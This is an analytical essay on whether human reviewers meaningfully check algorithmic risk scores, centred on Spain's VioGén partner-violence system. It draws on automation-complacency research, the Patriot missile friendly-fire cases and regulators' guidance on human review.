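VioGén does identify women in greater danger, but 55 of the 98 victims were still at the two lowest risk levels, where the police do least. Most women in the system are at those levels. Figures from Spain's equality ministry, the Ministerio de Igualdad, and from Eticas put the share at 87 to 96 percent of active cases between 2010 and 2021. If the score had contained no information, we would expect roughly 85 to 94 of the 98 victims to have been at those levels, rather than 55.

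The Interior Ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. Both objections are fair, and the ministry could settle them by publishing, for all 247 women, the risk level at the last assessment, the time between that assessment and the killing, and whether the killer was the partner covered by that assessment.

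The ministry's main defence is that the deaths amount to about 0.03 percent of 814,000 reported victims, and that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent since 2007. Homicide is rare among women who report violence and probably would be under any system, so the first figure can't show how well this one works. The fall in repeat attacks is more impressive.

### Why the fall in attacks doesn't settle it

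Even if repeat attacks did fall by that much, the algorithm may have contributed little. Spain passed its law against gender violence in 2004 and opened specialised courts in 2005. *La lucha contra la violencia de género* (2013), an article in the Interior Ministry's journal, also describes a national helpline that began in 2007, specialised police units and devices for keeping abusers away. Within VioGén, the shared case file and the scheduled calls might prevent attacks regardless of which formula set the risk level.

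The kind of case that reaches the police may also have changed. Suppose that 60 of every 100 reported men are very dangerous and 60 percent of those attack again, while only 10 percent of the other 40 do. The overall rate is 40 percent. Later, more women report less dangerous men, and the very dangerous group shrinks to 10 in every 100. The overall rate falls to 15 percent, although no woman is safer. The actual mix of Spanish cases also shifted a great deal. Women at negligible risk made up 67 percent of active cases in 2010, 79 percent in 2012 and 56 percent in 2016. Changes in the forms and in the rules for closing cases may explain part of this, which makes comparisons over time even harder.

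Eticas cites researchers who say legal, ethical and social reasons rule out a control group. Researchers could still test what protection achieves by comparing many women who scored just below a risk threshold with many who scored just above it, much as the REACH VET evaluation did with veterans. Under the old thresholds, a woman with 21.8 points and a woman with 22.0 were in nearly the same danger, but the second was rated medium risk and the police had to check on her sooner.

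There is better evidence that the score can predict repeat violence. A 2017 study by VioGén's own research team reported an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman whose partner attacked again had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman whose partner didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advises the programme, told the Times that VioGén can help inexperienced officers detect the risk to a woman they see late at night. A police commander in Seville, where about 20 new cases arrive every day, said it helps his teams prioritise. In 2020 Medina called VioGén one of the best tools available, and in 2024 he said its effectiveness was unclear. Both statements could well be true, because a tool can rank women by risk fairly well without anyone knowing how many attacks it has prevented.

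### An audit from outside

Eticas approached the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress helped. It offered to audit VioGén confidentially and for free. By its account, officials welcomed the idea but did nothing. Eticas then worked from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, an organisation of women who have survived domestic violence. They interviewed 31 women who had been through VioGén, surveyed seven lawyers and analysed public court records of homicides.

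The interviews are the most useful part. Over 80 percent of the women described problems with the questionnaire, and 35 percent had never learned their risk level. Many had answered the questions just after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the interview and went to hospital. Eticas acknowledges that these women don't represent all victims, but any formula will give bad scores if the answers are bad. The Times reports that VioGén repeatedly rated Luz, a woman from a village in southern Spain, as low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell everything to the police, some of whom knew her personally. Her level rose to extreme after she worked with a specialist lawyer.

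The homicide analysis is much weaker. Eticas identified 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 who had previously reported violence, and found that 71 had no protection order. It assumed that VioGén had rated these 71 as negligible or low risk. But judges, not VioGén, grant protection orders, and Gutiérrez's practice shows that a judge's decision may not match the score. The BBC's account of the audit says that the women recorded in VioGén had been at "negligible" or "medium" risk, but that can't be established from the court records either.

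Eticas also claims that victims without children systematically received lower scores. In its data, 6 of 21 women without children had protection orders, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. These figures again describe court decisions rather than VioGén scores, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if courts treated the two groups alike.

Juan José López Ossorio, who helped create VioGén and heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit by asking how Eticas could interpret data it didn't have. This is a good criticism of the homicide analysis, but Eticas lacked the data because the ministry withheld it. He also fears that an external audit could endanger the women in the files and compromise VioGén's procedures. Individual records need strict protection, since a violent man might use one to find his former partner, but totals for each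 risk level wouldn't carry that danger.

Because outsiders lack access, most of the people who evaluate VioGén built it or work for the ministry. López Ossorio wrote the main book on the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, with González Álvarez and Muñoz Rivas. The book lists Jorge Zurita Bayona as a collaborator, and Eticas cites a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona as its source for the 95 percent figure.

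### Lina's death and VioGén 2

In January 2025 a woman named Lina went to the police in Benalmádena, near Málaga, because her former partner was threatening her. VioGén rated her risk as medium, so an officer had to follow up within 30 days. She asked a court for a restraining order and didn't get one. On 9 February, about three weeks after her report, she died in a fire at her home. Police arrested her former partner, who had allegedly let himself in with his own key.

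If Lina had been rated high risk, she would have had a follow-up within a week. The BBC couldn't interview the judge in her case, and its report doesn't reveal whether the officer had any doubts about the score. Her death is therefore evidence that VioGén underestimated a danger, but not that anyone deferred to the software against their own judgement.

The government announced an overhaul, VioGén 2, in the same month Lina made her report. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, police must enter more information, and some women get personal protection plans. El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad* (2026) adds that the new system links 11 judicial and prison databases and alerts police to men who have abused previous partners. El Español dates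 the launch to 1 January 2025, but after Lina's death the BBC still described the removal of the negligible risk level as a future change, so the changes probably took effect in stages.

Abolishing the negligible-risk level seems to have changed the labels more than the ranking. In November 2024, VioGén rated about 85 percent of women with active cases as facing little risk. At the end of January 2026, the low level alone accounted for 85 percent of the 103,461 active cases, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *La protección policial por violencia de género supera los 103.000 casos activos*. Most women who would once have been rated at negligible risk are presumably now rated at low risk. That may still be an improvement if it gets them more regular checks.

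By mid-April 2026, 7 of the 16 women killed that year (44 percent) had been in VioGén, compared with about 30 percent in 2025. Six of the seven had court orders in force. One of the seven was Tulia, a 64-year-old from Córdoba who reported her former husband on a Saturday in April. VioGén rated her at medium risk, and he killed her the following Monday, an hour before a court hearing. Another was Victoria H., who was rated low risk and had a restraining order when her former husband stabbed her in January, according to El Español's *Málaga cierra el primer trimestre de 2026 con 5.032 mujeres protegidas* (2026). The ministry responded that VioGén is not infallible and that zero risk doesn't exist.

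Sixteen deaths are too few to show a trend. If the true share were still 30 percent, seven or more out of 16 would occur by chance about one time in six. The share can also rise for a good reason. When more women report violence, more of the eventual victims are already in the system.

Later reports don't show whether VioGén 2 ranks women's risk better than the old version did. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, put the number of active cases at 106,992 in November. Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reported that in October a prosecutor from the national office on violence against women called VioGén 2 a "good" tool, but that the units that assess victims were either overloaded or hadn't been set up. To find out whether the rankings improved, someone would have to compare repeat attacks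 at each risk level under the two versions.

### What the 95 percent can't show

The BBC and AlgorithmWatch trace the 95 percent acceptance rate to a 2014 study, though the Times attributed it to officials in 2024. The ministry replaced the questionnaire at least twice between that study and VioGén 2. Eticas still uses the figure to argue that officers are delegating their decisions to the software.

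Suppose VioGén produces 1,000 scores and 50 of them are wrong. One officer overrides exactly those 50. Another overrides 50 at random and catches two or three of the wrong ones.

| | Careful officer | Random officer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 95 percent | 95 percent |
| Wrong scores caught | 50 | 2 or 3 |
| Acceptance rate among wrong scores | 0 percent | About 95 percent |

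The overall rate is the same for the best possible officer and for one who may as well be rolling dice. The number that distinguishes them is

acceptance among wrong scores = wrong scores left unchanged ÷ all wrong scores

VioGén's rules make the overall rate even harder to interpret. Officers can't lower a score, so every score that is too high counts as accepted, even when the officer disagrees with it. If 30 of the 50 wrong scores are too high and 20 are too low, a perfect officer can override only the 20, so her acceptance rate is 98 percent and she looks more deferential than the officer who picks at random.

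The officer also fills in the form. If she thinks a woman is in serious danger but is unsure how to answer a question about jealousy or threats, she might choose the answer that raises the score and then accept the result. Her judgement would have changed the outcome without any override in the records. Nobody has shown how often this happens, but officers can use a lot of discretion even when the acceptance rate is high.

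A change in the rate would be more informative. Eticas cites a 2020 study that observed officers relying more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. If the cases were otherwise similar, this would suggest that officers check the score less when busy. Eticas had no data on how the change affected women's protection.

A low score can be accurate even if the woman is later harmed. If 14 percent of the women rated low risk suffer further harm, their scores may have accurately reflected a 14 percent risk, and an officer couldn't have known which of them would be harmed. Accepting a wrong score suggests automation bias only if the score conflicts with evidence available to the officer, as the faulty scores in Allegheny County did.

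The Basque police's tool, EPV-R, also lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it. A chief inspector told AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* that officers normally do raise it, but the force doesn't record how often. A preliminary study in 2022 found that the tool gave a low score to 53 percent of cases catalogued as high risk, and there is no count of how many of those scores officers corrected.

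### What Spain would have to publish

The ministry could start by publishing a table for each version of the form that compares the computed risk level with the level the officer set. For each combination, it should give the number of women whose partners attacked them again within a fixed period, such as six months. This would show whether women whose levels officers raised were in more danger than those whose levels they left unchanged. The protection that came with a higher level may have prevented some attacks, so the ministry would also need to report what protection each group received. Separate figures by officers' workload and training would show whether overrides become rarer or less accurate when one officer is responsible for 100 women.

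Specialists who haven't seen the computed level could re-interview a random sample of women within a few days, to find wrong scores without waiting for another attack. A score would count as wrong if the level was too low and the specialists found a serious danger that the first officer had evidence of. With 50 wrong scores in 1,000 interviews, the two officers in the example would be easy to tell apart. The women whose level was too low would also get better protection straight away.

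Ujué Agudo, a researcher who studies how AI influences people's decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before seeing the computer's. If Spanish officers recorded a risk level first, the ministry could count how often they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong score. The specialist interviews would be the hardest part to staff, because in 2021 only about 2,000 of the 27,000 officers who monitored VioGén cases specialised in gender violence.

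## How a good track record weakens checking

A police officer who has accepted hundreds of VioGén scores without hearing of any harm will probably check the next one less carefully, because she expects it to be right. That expectation makes people worse at noticing errors, and the track record behind it may be much weaker evidence than she thinks. Her agency can make both problems worse by cutting the staff and training that checking requires.

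### Complacency and rare errors

Complacency means checking a system less than is warranted. Checking a reliable system less often can be sensible, so evidence of complacency has to show that people miss failures they could have caught.

In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did other tasks while monitoring an automated system whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, they were substantially worse at detecting failures if the reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. People could evidently see the failures, but paid less attention to a steady system when they had other work to do, which a triage nurse with a full waiting room always has.

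People also become worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using searches like those of airport screeners looking for knives in luggage. Participants missed the target 7 percent of the time when it was present in 50 percent of searches, and 30 percent of the time when it was present in 1 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

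Detection gets even worse as targets become rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The data came from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

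People miss rare targets partly because they change how they decide. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes people who want more evidence before they report a rare target and who give up searching sooner. This also reduces false alarms, so it would be reasonable if misses and false alarms were equally bad. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. The obvious remedies don't seem to help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts that included having two people search together and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

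Suppose one risk score in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer handles 20 cases a day. She will see a wrong score about once every 50 working days. If she also doubts 1 percent of the correct scores, she will raise about ten mistaken concerns for every wrong score she sees. Her supervisor will learn that her doubts are usually unfounded, and she may well learn this too. A wrong score in a case file isn't much like a knife in a suitcase, so the laboratory miss rates may not apply to her. But wrong scores are as rare in her work as the items the game's players usually missed, and she is less likely to find out about the ones she misses.

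She also gets little practice, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators with the rest, including taking over when the system fails. The operator needs skill for the hardest cases, but automation has removed the routine work that would have taught her that skill.

### The recruiter experiment

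Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a more accurate AI can lead its user to make less accurate decisions. In his model, the user can either accept the AI's answer or work out the answer herself, which takes effort but always gives the right result. Suppose avoiding that effort is worth a tenth as much to her as a correct decision. If the AI's answer has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, she makes the effort and is always right. If a better AI lowers that chance to 5 percent, she accepts its answer and is wrong 5 percent of the time.

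She has made a sensible choice, because checking would have taken more effort than it was worth to her. In triage, though, the operator does the work of checking, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a wrong score, so an operator can check too little without being lazy or irrational.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and had each one judge the mathematical ability of applicants in 44 job applications. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, one right about 75 percent of the time, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

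Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85 percent AI, and followed its advice less often. They also did slightly better, but the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that accounted for their confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated the plain accuracy figures from the paper's results.

| AI the recruiters received | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
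|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3 percent |
| Weaker AI | About 75 percent | 75.4 percent |
| Better AI | About 85 percent | 74.4 percent |

Collins's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Dell'Acqua's. He thinks recruiters with the better AI interfered too much, since they could have been right 85 percent of the time by always following it. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because it barely reached statistical significance and the two groups had read differently worded descriptions of their AI. He is more confident in the result for time and effort.

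Collins seems right about this task. In Dell'Acqua's model, effort always produces the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people try less hard when they have a better AI, but weak evidence that their decisions suffer. Trying less would do more harm when an operator could have found a decisive fact with some effort, such as a police officer who didn't phone the neighbours.

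### What 300 clean cases prove

Even an operator who never gets bored needs to know how much trust a record justifies. Suppose a hospital checks 300 risk scores and finds no errors. If each score independently has a probability p of being wrong, then

chance of 300 clean cases = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

With an error rate of 1 percent, this chance is about 5 percent. So the hospital can be fairly confident that the rate isn't above 1 percent, but it can't rule out a rate just below that. The general version is called the rule of three. After n independent cases without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at 95 percent confidence, is about

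3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a health service that scores 100,000 people a year, an error rate of 1 percent would mean 1,000 wrong scores, and the 300 clean cases don't rule that out. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 clean cases. At 20 cases a day, the reviewer would need 150 working days to check them.

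Independence matters because if all 300 patients came from one ward during one winter, the hospital can learn little from them about how the score will perform elsewhere or in summer.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. If the checkers catch 70 percent of wrong scores, a clean run of 300 is worth only about 210 cases, and the limit rises to 1.4 percent. If they catch 27 percent, like the players looking for the rarest items, it rises to 3.7 percent. The hospital's record contains only the errors it has found:

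errors on record = errors made × share of errors found

When staff check the system's scores less, they find a smaller share of its errors, so its record looks better even though the scores are no more accurate. If a manager then relaxes the checks further, the record will look even better.

### Why past accuracy may not last

A long and carefully checked record can still mislead if a score's predictions drift away from the outcomes, as QCovid's did by mid-2020. Patriot, a US Army system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, is an unusually clear example of drift. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans, according to a government report quoted by The Register (2004). GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the audit office of the US Congress, found that a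 software fault made the tracking less accurate the longer the system ran, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Each hour without trouble might have reassured the crew, even as the risk of missing a missile grew. Army officials had received Israeli data showing some loss of accuracy two weeks before the attack.

Drift in a risk score more often comes from changes in the people and practices around it. Suppose doctors order a certain blood test only for patients who worry them. A model may learn to treat having had the test as a sign of danger, because it reflects the doctors' suspicions. If the hospital then starts testing everyone, having had the test no longer indicates danger, and the model will overstate the risk of thousands of healthy people. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against assuming that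 a system will stay within the conditions its designers expected, or that it will hand over to a person when it doesn't.

An average can also hide a group that the model serves badly. If a model is right for 97 percent of 9,500 people and 57 percent of the other 500, its overall accuracy is 95 percent. An average could hide REACH VET's weaknesses for women veterans in the same way. Clean cases from the majority don't show how well a model works for a smaller group. If only 15 of the hospital's 300 clean cases came from a particular group, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 18 percent.

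A score is also hard to judge because the help it triggers changes the outcomes that people later use to judge it. In a hypothetical case, police protect 1,000 women whom a model has flagged. Without protection, 100 of them would have been attacked, but protection prevents 60 of those attacks.

| | Without protection | What the police record |
|---|---|---|
| Women attacked | 100 | 40 |
| Women not attacked | 900 | 960 |
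| Share of flagged women attacked | 10 percent | 4 percent |

In the records, the 60 women whom protection saved look like false alarms. If 5 percent of unflagged women are attacked, the flagged women will seem safer, and the police may conclude that the model is useless. If developers retrain the model on these records, it may give lower risk scores to women who show signs of danger.

The opposite mistake makes a bad model look good. Suppose a hospital refuses intensive care to 100 patients because a model predicts that they will die anyway. Thirty would have survived with intensive care, but all 100 die without it. The hospital's records show 100 correct predictions and no errors. Thousands more such cases wouldn't reveal that many of these patients could have lived, however the hospital counted failures, because the patients the model was wrong about also die when they are refused care.

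### What agencies give up

An individual operator can become more careful again after a scare, but this is harder for an agency that has reorganised itself around a trusted system, because it may no longer employ people who can do the work without it. Checks that find nothing also look wasteful, which gives managers an ordinary reason to cut them. If the hospital with 300 clean cases responds by checking only 50 the following year and again finds no errors, it can rule out only error rates above about 6 percent for that year, even though everybody may be more confident than before.

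Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers and, as a result, became worse at noticing even obvious errors when the advice later went wrong. He argues that productivity targets have a similar effect in public agencies, where staff under time pressure begin to accept outputs routinely. When supervisors count completed cases, staff have a reason not to spend an hour on one doubtful score.

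### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot's later history shows all of this happening in one organisation. The system came out of the 1991 war with an excellent reputation based on poor evidence. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target for only about 9 percent of Patriot launches, and that the Army hadn't collected the data needed to know how well the system had worked. GAO had already testified in April 1992 that two main documents did not support the project manager's claim of success against 70 percent of Scuds.

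Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, writes that Patriot's apparent success led its crews' culture to emphasise "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but operators' training didn't cover this.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

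The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory factors. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered a coded signal to show that the plane was friendly, had a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery hadn't loaded the codes for another signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although much narrower criteria would have been enough for Iraq's known weapons. The battery crew's training had taught them to trust the system and recognise generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

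The inquiry also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited, because the plane's flight path was changing. The inquiry said the crew had about one minute to decide, whereas Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The crew might have been able to radio the neighbouring battery, which had a link to headquarters, in one minute but hardly in ten seconds.

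Patriot looked far more reliable when its errors were counted per flight than per engagement. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles that Patriot units engaged. Two friendly planes shot down in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements by US Patriot units, and two of those, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. A crew about to fire needed to know the rate per engagement. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise estimate, but friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even if the system very rarely misclassified them, those errors would make up a large share of its alarms. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which trusting the software makes more sense.

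The Army had also let skills decline. According to a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills officers needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied" after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and to judge crews on routine drills. Even after the shootings, the Army struggled to correct this. When it tested new Patriot software in 2006, crews again shot at friendly aircraft far too often, and the request to release the software mostly left out these human problems.

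The evidence is mixed on whether complacency alone explains the shootings. The general who commissioned Hawley's project saw "absolute trust in automation". *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the Tornado's attackers had followed the rules in what they perceived as self-defence. A more sceptical crew with the same missing codes and the same orders might also have fired. Hawley warns against blaming the operators, who did what the Army had trained them to do, and puts much of the responsibility on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The case is therefore better evidence about institutions than about the attention of individual operators.

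Civilian triage shares some of these features. A police officer may also receive a category without seeing how close the case was to the threshold, work from an incomplete record, and have training that covers the software's routine operation better than its failures. Missing information counted as a sign of danger in the Tornado case, where it contributed to two deaths, and in QCovid, England's shielding model, where it led to an unnecessary letter.

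The differences between Patriot and these prediction systems matter as much as the similarities. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming at them, while a clinician or police officer can usually pause without fearing for their own life. Holding fire would have saved both planes, but in triage the mistake is often to withhold help. Everyone also soon knew that Patriot had hit the wrong target, whereas a woman whom the police wrongly rate as low risk may suffer further violence without reporting it, so her case can stay in the records as a success.

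### When checking less makes sense

Still, checking every score may stop being worthwhile as a model improves. Suppose one score in 50 is wrong, each check takes ten minutes, and checkers catch 70 percent of the errors. Catching one error then takes about 12 hours of work. If only one score in 1,000 is wrong, it takes about 240 hours. A police force could do a great deal for women in danger by spending those 240 hours on visits instead, and that choice would hardly be complacent. Checkers also override some correct scores by mistake, and these mistakes may come to outnumber the corrections.

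This argument holds as long as the error rate stays near one in 1,000, which requires a stable setting. If the questionnaire, the treatments or the mix of patients changes, the agency should go back to checking more until it has fresh evidence.

The agency also has to measure the error rate using outcome data that don't depend on the score or on the operators who accept it. These data are fairly easy to get for cardiac arrest alerts, because the ambulance crew finds out whether the patient's heart has stopped, whatever the software reported. It is hard to get them for predictions of violence, because protection changes the outcome and many victims never report a second attack.

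Finally, the harm a single error can do has to be limited. The time saved on 1,000 correct scores can outweigh one needless letter, but it's much harder to weigh against a death, especially when the agency has only shown that fewer than one in 100 scores are wrong. An error often does more harm on one side of a threshold than on the other. For example, England's light checks on additions to the shielding list wouldn't have been enough for the people it left out.

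Spain has most reason to keep checking low VioGén scores, because the outcome data on them fall short and a mistake can do serious harm. Reading once through the 87,937 low-risk cases active in January 2026, at ten minutes each, would take about 14,700 hours, or a little over seven hours for each of Spain's roughly 2,000 specialist officers. Ten minutes is too short to interview anyone again, but it may be long enough to notice that the file contradicts the score.

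## What makes a human sign-off a real review

A sign-off, meaning a reviewer's recorded approval of a score, is a real review if the reviewer would have decided differently had the score been wrong in a way they could discover. For example, an officer who notices that a woman's VioGén file contradicts her low risk score can help her only if the officer has time to follow it up and the authority to change the score. Without both, the officer's sign-off leaves the software's score in place.

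To correct a wrong score, a reviewer has to get through several steps:

chance of correction = chance that contrary evidence is within reach × chance that she looks at it × chance that she sees what it means × chance that she then departs from the score

If a reviewer succeeds at each of the four steps 80 percent of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, she corrects 41 percent of wrong scores. If managers then make overrides so unpleasant that she acts on only one in ten of the errors she recognises, she corrects 5 percent, even though she recognises as many errors as before.

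A reviewer needs information of her own, enough time, competence, authority to depart from the score, and no penalty for doing so. Her employer also needs a record of her reasons, or it can't find out whether she has these things. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS) adopts a similar list from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, agency, and "fitting intentions", meaning the operator wants to protect the people affected.

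### How a missing condition empties a review

A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it can do little more than repeat the calculation. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gives examples of what such a reviewer might miss. An algorithm may flag a payment as fraud because of a misplaced comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is protected. A woman hiding from a violent man might well have a protected address. A reviewer can catch such errors if she can open the original entry or call the person, but not if her screen shows only "high risk".

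A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, without breaks. If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly, she can read 48 and must approve the other 152 unread. Reading all 200 would take about 33 hours, which is more than four reviewers can do in one shift. The AP sets no minimum review time because the right amount depends on the decision. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits for two American advocacy groups, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) say staff numbers should rise with the caseload, though the cost will probably offset some of the savings an agency hoped for. They also suggest that an agency that can't review decisions in time should consider presuming in the applicant's favour. That could work for welfare payments, but not when there isn't enough help for everyone, such as when 40 patients need a hospital's 20 free beds.

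A competent reviewer must understand both the decision and the score. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers in the Basque Country reportedly often lacked the training to interpret scores from EPV-R, the region's tool for partner violence, and were unsure how to use them. Some followed the tool's recommendations uncritically. The AP notes that checking an algorithm can be harder than making the decision without it. It suggests using a team when no one person understands both the decision and the score.

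Some reviewers have no real authority. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS says the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Reviewers can also lack authority for practical reasons. The AP gives the example of a manager who sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to correct the system.

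Advisers at Polish job centres could override an algorithm's decisions but were discouraged from doing so. Between 2014 and 2019, the algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. According to the AP, advisers rarely changed the results. The EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The advisers' handbook warned that the system recorded every change. One adviser remembered a trainer, who had helped design the tool, telling staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

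Targets can have the same effect without threats. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent many of them debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management rewarded volume, and the EDPS says many employees processed them without proper review.

### What nobody can tell from a signature

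People usually can't see how a reviewer reached her decision, just as they often complain that they can't see how an algorithm produced its answer. The same signature could come from someone who read the whole file and agreed, someone who glanced at the score, or someone who thought the score was wrong and kept quiet. Asking the reviewer later doesn't help much, since the pilots in the cockpit experiments sincerely remembered checking cues that weren't there.

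Her agency would need a log made at the time. A useful one would contain the following:

| What the log records | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|
| The score, the model version and everything else on the screen | Whether the reviewer had a warning or a confidence level in front of her |
| The records she opened, and for how long | Whether she looked at anything besides the score |
| Her own judgement before she saw the score, where she made one | Whether the score changed her mind |
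| Her decision, and any disagreement she had no power to act on | Whether her approval concealed a doubt |
| The fact that decided the matter, for approvals as well as overrides | Whether she had a checkable reason |
| How many cases she had handled that day | Whether checking declines as the workload grows |
| What her supervisor did about an override | Whether departing from the score has a price |
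| What later happened to the person, and what help they received | Whether her decisions were good ones |

For VioGén, the row on disagreement would show how often officers think a score is too high, since they can't currently lower it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that agencies track when and how staff intervene, and investigate if the number of overrides suddenly drops. The AP treats the rejection rate as a starting point for further investigation, which is about all the rate can justify.

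A log can show that a file was open for ten minutes, but not that the reviewer read it. Logging overrides can also discourage them, as it did in Poland, where the system recorded changes and an adviser could avoid attention by making none. Recording the reasons for approvals too would remove that advantage, particularly if the people who analyse the log don't also decide on promotions. The AP holds that reviewers shouldn't be punished for a mistake but that the organisation must still be able to assess the quality of their work, and any employer will find it hard to do both when a mistake has contributed to a death.

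### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that better working conditions would be enough. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other papers on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by computer, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. His argument runs as follows:

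1. These policies assume that reviewers can recognise a bad output and weigh what the model leaves out.
2. Most research finds that they can't do this reliably. They accept wrong outputs, reject right ones and give more weight to whatever the model measures.
3. Explaining the model to them, or telling them to check it, doesn't solve the problem.
4. Officials nevertheless cite the human reviewer as the reason that a doubtful system is safe to use.
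5. When the system fails, they can blame the reviewer instead of the people who chose it.
6. So requiring human oversight reduces scrutiny of faulty systems without reliably reducing the harm they do.

The first three steps stem from a puzzle in Bainbridge's work on automation. An agency adopts a model because it predicts better than the staff, then has the same staff check its predictions.

The evidence that reviewers fail is strong for some kinds of work. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. But he gives only half a sentence to the Allegheny County screeners, who caught many scores that were too low. The screeners had evidence that the calculation lacked, while the London officers were comparing faces, much as the computer had done, and this probably explains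 much of the difference in results. Green seems right about people who must second-guess a prediction from the same data, but too pessimistic about those with evidence of their own. He does accept that research could improve oversight, though he calls the extent an open question.

He also argues that if an algorithm needs many overrides, the agency should fix it or stop using it. This makes sense for recurring errors. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a system that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They would have senior staff correct the system instead of leaving caseworkers to correct each case. But no redesign will include every rare fact, so reviewers still have work to do even when the model is very good.

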